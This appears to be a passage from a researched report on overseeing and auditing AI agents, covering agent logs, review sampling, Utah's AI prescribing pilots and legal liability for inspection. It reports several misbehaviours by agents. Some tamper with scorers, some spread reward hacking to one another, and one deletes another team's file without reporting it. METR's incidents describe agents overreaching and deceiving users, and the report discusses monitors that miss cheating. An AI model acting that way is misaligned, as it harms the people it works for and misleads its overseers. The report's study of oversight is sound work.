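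Keeping such a record adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a program that intercepts each action before it takes effect, checks it against policy and writes a signed, chained entry. The median delay over 1,000 actions was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. At one action per claim, the shop would add about 14 minutes of computing time a month. The checks might cause more trouble than the logging. The program stopped all 48 attacks in a test but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate the shop would have 1,200 false alarms a month, so it might prefer to log every action and block only a few kinds.

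Organisations that lose their logs can still recover some information if they prepared for the loss. One method that Nian and colleagues describe slightly adjusts the wording each agent produces, leaving a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the agent. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor with the right keys could correctly attribute about 82% to 87% of the text without the usual labels. In a harsher test that removed every identifier, success on a different measure was between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method could show which agent wrote the customer's refusal email, but not which date the agent had used. Nian and colleagues developed all three tools behind these results, and have not yet shown a complete audit of one system.

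The loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. A record detailed enough to explain a refund also shows what the customer bought, what she wrote to the shop and perhaps why she returned the product. South warns that the identifiers that make an agent's actions traceable could also let someone follow a person across many services and build a profile.

The shop can reduce this risk by recording only the fields its rules need. It can also keep a customer's letter elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that this lets an auditor detect later changes to the document without the log revealing its contents. A hash hides a long letter well but a date poorly, because anyone can hash every date in the year and look for a match. Dates need encryption, which *Agent Flight Recorder* uses so that an auditor can open selected entries while the others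 remain unreadable.

Deleting personal data need not break the chain either. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system whose hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, but not the encrypted content itself, so an operator can erase the content after a set period and the chain will still verify. The shop could then prove that it refused a claim on 10 March, but it could no longer work out why, so it should keep the dates for as long as a customer can still dispute the refusal.

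## Deciding how much to review, and who reviews it

A good record lets the shop find any wrong denial, but only if somebody looks for it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from the AI testing organisation METR, includes 25 incidents in which an AI agent both overreached and deceived people, and 5 in which the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident "if applied".

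A principal may review an agent's work to stop particular mistakes or to learn how often the agent makes them. These purposes require different amounts of review and often different cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shop checks *n* claims, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If the agent gets a share *p* of all claims wrong, each claim has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, and the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, we can ask which rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

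(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the shop checks *n* cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean cases put the limit at 3%. Lowering it to 0.2% takes 1,500 clean cases, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. The shop handles 100,000 claims a month, so it would have to check every claim for two and a half years without finding a mistake to reach three million.

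The refund agent would probably fail the smaller test too. Its error rate is 0.2%, so a sample of 1,500 claims contains three mistakes on average, and only about one such sample in twenty contains none. Finding one mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.32% for 1,500 claims.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they miss one in five, a clean sample limits only the rate of mistakes they would have noticed, and the shop needs 1,875 clean claims to bring the limit for all mistakes down to 0.2%. The sample must also resemble the claims the shop wants to know about. The first 1,500 claims in March are a poor guide to the weeks after Christmas, and the shop has to start the count again if the provider changes the model.

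Cases also have to be independent of one another, which is doubtful when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on cheating with 20,111 AI agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Thousands of clean tests on isolated agents would therefore be weak evidence about a team in which one agent has started to cheat. Catching that agent may not be enough, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. The shop has this problem if its agent reads past decisions as examples.

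### How much depends on the system

Some agents go wrong so often that a reviewer will notice within minutes. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, undermining the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. The share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models.

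The formula behind the rule of three also gives the number of runs a reviewer must check to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one cheat, assuming the reviewer recognises it:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Runs to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

A shop that rented the worst of these models could discover the cheating quickly, and should then replace the model instead of hiring more reviewers. A shop that rented the best model and checked 50 runs would probably see no cheating and might wrongly conclude that there was none.

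These rates come from test scenarios, so nobody should expect the same figures from a refund system. An average can also obscure large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If the shop's work resembled that one scenario, the average would understate the model's cheating rate for that work by a factor of 25.

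### Three ways to review the refund agent

Suppose the shop holds the agent's decisions until reviewers have had a chance to check them, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors in the claims they read. The shop could have reviewers read all 100,000 claims, a random 10%, or the 10% that software flags as most likely to be wrong. Assume the flagged claims contain 60% of the errors.

| Scheme | Claims read | Errors among them | Errors stopped | Errors that reach customers |
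|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Random 10% | 10,000 | 20 | 16 | 184 |
| Flagged 10% | 10,000 | 120 | 96 | 104 |

Reviewing flagged cases stops six times as many errors as reviewing a random selection, for the same amount of reading. The flags might mark refusals close to the deadline, expensive items, or claims where the customer's receipt contradicts the agent's dates. Reviewing everything stops the most errors, but whether stopping the extra 64 is worth ten times the reading depends on the cost.

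Random selection is much better for measuring the agent's error rate. If reviewers find 16 errors in a random tenth of the claims and usually notice 80% of errors, the shop can estimate that the agent makes about 200 errors a month. A manager who extrapolated from the flagged claims, which have an error rate of 1.2%, would estimate 1,200 errors a month. That is far too high because the rate among the other 90,000 claims is only about 0.09%.

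A random sample can also prevent harm beyond the 16 errors in the table, because errors often share a cause. In March, 150 of the 200 wrong denials occurred because the agent counted from dispatch. A random 10% would include about 15 of these, and reviewers would notice about 12, probably enough to reveal the pattern. Correcting the fault would also protect customers whose claims nobody reviews.

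It therefore makes sense for the shop to combine the two, reviewing the flagged claims and a random 1,500 of the unflagged ones, which would normally contain one or two errors. If reviewers found ten, the shop would know that its flags were missing a new kind of mistake. The random sample also helps if an agent learns which claims get flagged, since it cannot learn which others the shop will draw.

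### When a late review is too late

If the shop sent decisions immediately and reviewed them afterwards, a fault would keep doing harm until someone found it. If the courier errors were spread evenly over March, a review after the first week would have found the pattern after about 34 wrong denials instead of 150.

Suppose the customer left a memory card in the camera, and the agent orders the warehouse to wipe it and resell the camera. A reviewer who discovers this a week later can get her the $500 but can't recover her photographs. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. An auditor could later explain the loss, but no one could restore the file without a backup.

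Most reported harm is recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, classified by an AI model. About 41% describe no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, 17% a loss that was costly to recover from, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a badly worded email, so a typical business should not expect the same proportions. But they suggest that reviewing every act beforehand would delay a lot of work to prevent serious harm in a small share of it.

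A delay can often make an act reversible. If the warehouse keeps refused goods untouched for 30 days, the shop can review the refusal within that time. If software moves deleted files to a bin before erasing them, a daily check may be early enough. The shop can then require advance approval only for acts it can neither delay nor undo. Checking a 10% sample of those acts is a poor safeguard, because the other 90% go through unchecked.

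Chains of agents make it harder to know when an act is still reversible. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, warn that later agents may treat an earlier agent's mistake as fact and act on it irreversibly before any person has seen the whole chain. If one agent misreads the delivery date and another orders the wipe, reviewing refusals at the end of the week can still save the refund but is too late to save the photographs, so the wipe has to be approved beforehand.

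### What Utah's prescribing pilot can show

In October 2026, Utah began a year-long pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. In the first, which covers up to 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the third, a physician reviews a sample of its decisions every week.

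The first stage protects patients well because the physician can stop a bad prescription. But even if all 100 prescriptions are right, the error rate could be as high as 3%. A mistake that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not appear among them.

After 500 clean cases the limit falls to 0.6%, which would still allow 120 wrong prescriptions among 20,000 patients. The physician can no longer prevent the first use of a wrong treatment, but can tell the patient within a day or so to stop. That risk is reasonable for most acne creams, but much less so for a drug that can do serious harm with one dose.

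Sample size limits what the final stage can show. At 30 prescriptions a week, it would take 50 weeks to reach 1,500, nearly the length of the whole pilot. Weekly sampling is better at detecting a sudden deterioration, such as one caused by a software update. It protects few individual patients, because reviewers never see most prescriptions. No physician can tell from a prescription that the patient will develop a rash ten days later, so the company also needs to follow up with patients at every stage.

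The rule of three also requires a definition of an error. Nolla has said that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the first 100 patients would produce about four disagreements, and the chance of none would be under 2%. But two careful doctors may choose different creams for the same face, so a simple agreement rate combines dangerous mistakes with differences of taste. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers in that pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

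Utah set explicit pass marks for a third system, the company Legion's tool for renewing some psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, reviewed in advance, and the next 1,000 must meet a 99% threshold in a later review. These marks are useful but looser than they look, because a system with nine disagreements in 1,000 would pass even though its true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%.

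In Doctronic's pilot, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers sample about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Separating the classes is sensible, because 250 correct renewals of blood-pressure tablets are little evidence that the system will renew antidepressants correctly. With separate reviews, each class starts with its own limit of 1.2%, however many prescriptions the system has renewed overall. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reported that a clinician was still authorising every request in November 2026.

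It also matters who does the reviewing. The first results from Doctronic's pilot came from the company's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has started an independent review. Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring. A company knows its own system best and can correct it fastest, but it also has an interest in reaching the next stage. Having an outside physician re-read some of the same cases, without seeing the first verdict, would show whether the company's reviewers were too lenient.

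Utah may soon define proper review much more narrowly. A draft law from November, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The definition excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran, and letting an output go ahead unless somebody objects. It also excludes review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

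Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot could satisfy this definition. The definition suits review that protects the patient the clinician is seeing. The later stages can still protect future patients, and they produce more evidence about the AI than the first stage does.

### What human reviewers miss

The three schemes assume that reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. That figure may be too high because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice or to stop looking for problems it has not pointed out. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to point out an event, the volunteers missed it 41% of the time, while those working without the aid missed only 3%.

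Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but they can still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. If the shop's reviewers caught 46% of the agent's errors instead of 80%, reading every claim would stop 92 errors a month, and reading only the flagged claims would stop 55.

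Rare errors are also easy to miss. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who reads every refund claim sees one error per 500 claims, compared with one per 83 or so for a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims.

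Reading everything looks even worse once the reviewer's time is considered, because a reviewer given more claims can catch fewer errors in total. One employee working 160 hours a month would have less than six seconds for each of 100,000 claims, but nearly a minute for each of 10,000. If the rush reduced the share of errors caught from 80% to 40%, reading everything would catch only 80 errors, while carefully reading just the flagged claims would catch 96.

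People who use AI agents every day seem to tire of constantly approving their requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. We can't infer from this how many they read, since most of the requests may have been harmless. An earlier study by the company, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which may be a better use of their attention.

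Lawmakers relied on human reviewers long before these agents existed. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the job such policies give them. He thought the policies made flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. He wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. Green wrote about an earlier generation of systems, mostly ones that advised officials, so his evidence doesn't show how well people supervise today's agents. His demand for proof is still reasonable, and a shop can meet it with little effort.

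The shop could test its assumption that reviewers catch 80% of wrong refusals by planting 50 refusals it knows to be wrong among the claims they read, and removing any they miss before a customer receives one. If reviewers catch 40, the assumption is about right. If they catch 15, the shop learns that its review is weak without waiting for customers to be harmed. It could also ask reviewers to calculate the deadline themselves before they see the agent's answer, so they can compare the two.

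Software can do some of the reading. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to read records of other models' work and label any cheating. The institute tested the monitor against cases people had identified by hand, and warns that it may still miss some cheating, so its counts are minimum figures. For the shop, an AI reviewer could read all 100,000 claims without tiring or rushing. But if it runs on the same model as the refund agent, it may also count from dispatch and approve the same mistakes. It may be best to have the AI reviewer flag claims, and have people read those and a random sample of the rest.

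### The moral crumple zone

A weak review can harm the reviewer as well as the customer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

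In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and the lone safety driver was looking at her phone.

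Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly at fault, because watching the road was her job and she could have put the phone away. But her fault doesn't excuse Uber's. Uber had given her the task of watching a machine for hours when it hardly ever needed help, which people are known to do badly. It could also have audited how its drivers were coping. The investigators noted that Uber was able to review recordings of its drivers' behaviour but rarely did so.

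AI can also change how harshly people judge a reviewer. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided against the radiologist. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did, but this fell to 49% when participants were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, and 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. The participants were judging written cases, not serving on real juries, but their answers suggest that a reviewer's reputation may depend on whether people are told how often the system is wrong.

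Suppose an employee at the shop approves the refusal of the camera claim in six seconds, on a screen that shows "33 days, late" but not the delivery date. The employee's name is now on the decision. Artzt and deVadoss argue that oversight is meaningful only when the person responsible has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. The employee lacked both the time and the delivery date, so most of the fault lies with whoever designed the review. To make that visible later, the shop's record should include who clicked "approve", what the screen displayed and how long the employee had to look at it.

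## What the law makes of a power to inspect and of a missing record

The contract of sale obliges the shop to refund customers it wrongly denied, even if it never reviewed the denials. A power to inspect matters more for someone who has no contract with the victim. For instance, the customer has never heard of the provider, but the provider may be able to read every denial on its own servers. In similar cases about factories, building sites, pizza franchises and home inspections, courts have mostly held that being able to inspect does not by itself make anyone liable, but there are important exceptions.

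### A right to inspect is not a duty to inspect

In 1992 Wal-Mart drew up standards on matters such as pay, working hours and child labour, and put them into its contracts with foreign suppliers. Under a paragraph headed "Right of Inspection", Wal-Mart would take measures such as visiting factories, and could cancel the orders of any supplier that broke the standards or refused a visit. Workers in China, Bangladesh and three other countries later sued Wal-Mart, alleging that only 8% of the audits in 2004 were unannounced and that its inspectors were under pressure to write good reports about bad factories.

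In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, assumed that the workers' allegations were true and still ruled against them. It held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers without taking on a duty to do so. The contracts penalised suppliers who broke the standards, but set no penalty for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. A company can choose not to use a right to inspect, but if it has a duty to inspect, whoever is owed that duty can complain when the company fails to do it.

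The workers also argued that monitoring them made Wal-Mart their employer. The court disagreed, saying that an employer directs the daily work, while Wal-Mart's inspectors only checked whether suppliers kept to their contracts.

The California Supreme Court faced a harder case in *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002), because the inspectors had seen the danger. Paul Hooker operated a crane for a contractor building an overpass for Caltrans, the state's transport department. The crane took up 18 feet of the overpass's 25-foot width when its stabilising legs were out, so he pulled them in to let vehicles pass. One day he returned to the crane, swung the boom without putting the legs out again, and died when the crane tipped over.

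The senior Caltrans representative on site had seen crane operators pull in the legs and knew that this made a crane unstable. Caltrans's engineer could have stopped the work. The court still held that Caltrans was not liable merely for keeping control over safety. Hooker's widow had to show that Caltrans had used its control in a way that "affirmatively contributed" to the accident, and letting traffic through was not enough.

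Justice Werdegar dissented. She would have let a jury consider who could see the danger, who could have removed it and at what cost. She also found it odd that a promise to take a safety measure could make a hirer liable but a power written into the contract could not, since workers might equally expect the hirer to use that power.

Part of the court's reasoning applies only to employees. Workers' compensation insurance had already paid Hooker's widow, and in return the law shielded the contractor from a lawsuit. The judges thought it unfair for Caltrans to pay more than the contractor, which was more responsible for the accident. In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2021), the same court left open whether a hirer who keeps control owes more to unrelated third parties, such as passers-by. A customer of the shop is more like a passer-by than like a crane operator. Even so, a right to inspect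 progress or receive reports does not usually count as keeping control, because the hirer must be able to limit how the contractor does the work.

Even frequent inspections may not be enough to make a franchisor liable for what happens in a franchised store. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), an employee of a franchised store alleged that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her, and sued Domino's as well as the store. Domino's set detailed standards for making and delivering pizza. Its area leader visited the store every two weeks, other inspectors came four times in a year, and the company could track some sales through the store's computer system. The area leader also told the owner to get rid of the assistant manager.

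The California Supreme Court still held that Domino's was not vicariously liable for the harassment. Domino's had control over the pizza, but the franchise owner hired, supervised and disciplined the staff, and Domino's had no right to take over those decisions.

### Where supervision and profit are enough

US copyright law holds someone vicariously liable for another's infringement if they have the right and ability to supervise it and a direct financial interest in it, even if they don't know about the particular infringement. A concert hall that earns money from an unlicensed performance can be liable even if its manager never listened to the music.

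The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to a file-sharing service in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). Napster's users exchanged copyrighted songs, which attracted more users, and Napster's future revenue depended on that growth. Napster had reserved the right to close any account for any reason. The court held that a company in this position must use its right to police "to its fullest extent", and that it is liable if it ignores infringement for profit. The ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only that the record companies would probably win.

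The court also required Napster to police only what its existing system allowed it to find. That system did not read the contents of the songs, so the company could not be expected to recognise them that way. But it could search the list of file names, as its users did, and block people who offered infringing songs. This limit is sensible, although a company could take advantage of it by building a system that finds very little.

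The financial half of the test matters too. A jury ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay $1 billion because it kept serving customers whom record companies had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee, whatever its customers did online, and so did not profit directly from the downloads. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court rejected the remaining claim, for contributory infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that such a claim now requires a company to have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough.

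Copyright owners can win without proving that the defendant knew about the infringement if the defendant could supervise it and profited directly from it. If the defendant did not profit directly, even proof that it knew the details may not help the owners.

### Looking carelessly, or claiming to look

Someone with no duty to inspect can acquire one by agreeing to do it. The usual American rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which *Charles Grogan v. Daniel Uggla* (2017), a decision of the Tennessee Supreme Court, sets out in full. It applies to anyone who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If they do it carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they are liable in any of three situations:

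- their carelessness increased the risk
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the victim
- the client or the victim relied on them.

In one of the Restatement's examples, a company inspects the lift in another firm's office building. The inspection company's employee does the job badly and reports that the lift is in good condition. The lift falls and injures someone who works there, and the inspection company is liable.

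The second situation covers many safety consultants. The Arkansas Supreme Court said in *Wilson v. Rebsamen Ins., Inc.* (1997) that a consulting firm that agrees to do safety inspections for an employer owes a duty of care to people injured because of its negligent inspections. Georgia's highest court called section 324A the majority rule when it adopted the section in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980).

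After a worker died in an accident involving a forklift attachment, his employer's insurer faced a claim that it should have noticed the danger when it inspected the premises. In a decision excerpted in *torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014), the Vermont Supreme Court rejected the claim, explaining that an inspector who merely fails to discover a danger has not increased it, since the attachment would have been just as dangerous without an inspection.

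An inspector is also liable only for the inspection they agreed to do. In the Tennessee case, a guest fell from an upstairs deck when the railing gave way. The builder had used nails meant for interior work. A home inspector had recently pushed the railing and found it firm, but his contract covered only a visual inspection for the buyer's benefit and excluded checks against the building code. The court held that he owed the guest no duty.

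A parent company can also take on a duty to outsiders by supervising its subsidiaries. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), people in Zambia sued a local mining company and its British parent over pollution from a copper mine. The UK Supreme Court held that issuing group-wide policies may not create such a duty, but that it can if the parent "takes active steps", such as training and supervision, to see that its subsidiaries follow them (quoted in *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care*, 2019). A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may owe the duty even if it does not actually supervise them, according to the law firm RPC's *Duty of care can exist between parent company and third parties*.

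UKSCBlog's *Case Comment* stresses that the judges decided only whether English courts could hear the case, not whether Vedanta was liable. The ruling still contrasts with the one on Wal-Mart, which also told the public that it improved the lives of its suppliers' workers. That statement did not help the workers in court. One difference is that Vedanta owned much of the company it was said to supervise, whereas Wal-Mart only bought goods from its suppliers.

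### When checking made things worse

In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board run by Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy screened messages for offensive language, let volunteers delete them, and advertised itself as a family service that controlled its content. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that this made Prodigy a publisher, which could be liable for a user's message much as a newspaper is for a reader's letter. Four years earlier, a federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival that did not review the messages in question, as more like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or should know what a book contains.

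A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not looking. Congress reversed the result in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else has written. It separately protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so it didn't protect Napster.

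Section 230 would probably not help the shop either, because it protects a service only against claims about information that somebody else provided, and the shop's agent writes the refusals itself. But the episode shows that a legislature can separate checking from liability when it wants more checking.

### What counts besides access

| Who could check | What else there was | Liable? |
|---|---|---|
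| Wal-Mart | A contractual right to inspect; some inspections | No |
| Caltrans | Power to stop the work; knowledge of the danger | No |
| Domino's | Detailed standards and regular visits, but no control over staff discipline | No |
| Napster | Power to block users; direct financial benefit | Probably |
| The lift inspector | An agreement to inspect; a false assurance that people relied on | Yes |
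| Vedanta | Alleged training and supervision of its subsidiary | Arguable |
| Prodigy | Editorial control, advertised to the public | Yes, until Congress changed the law |

Under the cases, a power to check does not always create liability, even when it is combined with control, profit, a promise or knowledge.

Vicarious liability in copyright law requires profit. Profit matters much less elsewhere, as in the cases of Domino's, which took a percentage of the store's sales, and Wal-Mart, which allegedly benefited from prices so low that suppliers had to break the rules to meet them.

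For control to create liability, it has to affect the conduct that did the harm. Domino's enforced its standards vigorously, but they didn't cover how managers treated their staff. A hirer who tells a contractor to use a faulty machine is more exposed to liability, because that instruction helps cause the accident. In *Sandoval*, the court distinguished a hirer who induced the harmful conduct from one who "just failed to prevent" it.

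A promise can turn a right to inspect into a duty. The California court made this exception in Hooker's case, saying that a hirer who promises a safety measure and carelessly fails to provide it should be liable for a resulting injury. The promise also limits the duty, as the home inspector's case shows.

Knowledge is the most puzzling of the four, since Caltrans and Cox both knew what was happening. Martin Sandoval's case suggests an explanation. Qualcomm, a technology company, had switched off one electrical circuit for a contractor to inspect and warned the contractor that the others were live. The contractor had the cover of a live circuit removed without telling everyone. Sandoval, who was working for the contractor, touched that circuit with a metal tape measure and suffered third-degree burns over a third of his body. A jury put 46% of the fault on Qualcomm, but the court overturned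 the verdict because the contractor knew about the danger. The result could have been different if Qualcomm had kept the danger secret, because California law requires a landowner who knows or should know of a hidden hazard to disclose it to a contractor who does not know about it and could not reasonably discover it.

One party's knowledge of a danger therefore matters most when the person who could act on it does not know about it. Hooker's employer could see the crane's legs as well as Caltrans could, but a software provider that finds a fault in its model may be the only party that can see it.

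The law therefore does not attach liability to the power to audit alone. Napster comes closest, because the court required the company to use whatever power it had, but even there the power created liability only together with profit. Where someone already has a duty of care, however, failing to make an easy check is good evidence of carelessness. Air Canada, for example, could easily have compared its chatbot's answers with its own fare policy.

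### When the record is missing

A person who sues normally has to prove their case, so a missing record tends to help whoever did the harm. Courts have long made an exception for people who hide or destroy evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

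Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records in US federal courts. It applies when a party should have kept a record because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the record.

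The rule leaves a large gap because it punishes the loss of a record that existed, not the failure to create one. A firm that never logs what its agent does has no record to destroy, and a firm that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days is usually safe if nobody has threatened to sue.

The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

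- **Disclosure.** If the claimant shows enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets.
- **A presumption against silence.** If the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- **A presumption for complex products.** If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

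The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter most to a company that has evidence and refuses to produce it. A company with no logs can truthfully say it has nothing to disclose, although the third presumption may still apply.

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Product Liability Directive is linked to the Act because it requires courts to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's introductory notes mention products that lack a legally required logging function.

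These logging duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, set December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as credit scoring and welfare decisions, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent is probably not on the high-risk list, so a shop that wants good logs can't rely on the AI Act to require them.

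### The shop and its provider

Suppose the provider's contract with the shop lets the provider read the agent's logs "to improve the product", but nobody at the provider opens them in March. That clause would give a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused only a weak argument against the provider, because the provider, like Wal-Mart, reserved a right to inspect but did not promise to use it.

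If the provider also sells the shop a weekly review of refusals and then skips every review in March, the shop can sue it for breaking the contract. The customer probably still can't use section 324A, because losing $500 is not physical harm. But if the agent also handled safety complaints, and a careless review left a customer using a charger that later caught fire, that customer could have a serious claim against the provider.

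Suppose instead that the provider reads the logs and adjusts the agent to refuse more claims near the deadline. A court would then have a much better reason to examine the provider's own conduct, whoever else was involved, because the provider used its control over the decisions that cost customers money.

How the shop pays the provider may also matter. A flat monthly fee resembles Cox's, while a commission of 5% on every refund the agent refuses would give the provider a direct interest in refusals, including wrong ones. Copyright's rule doesn't extend to refunds, so the commission would not make the provider vicariously liable. But it could still count against the provider if a court had to decide why the provider ignored a fault.

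If the provider does not pass on the shop's report of the courier fault, a second shop that uses the same agent could sue the provider, by analogy with the rule on a landowner's hidden hazard. The analogy is imperfect, because the Californian rule concerns physical injuries on someone's land, and courts are more reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. The second shop would do better to sue under its contract, especially if the provider had promised to report faults.

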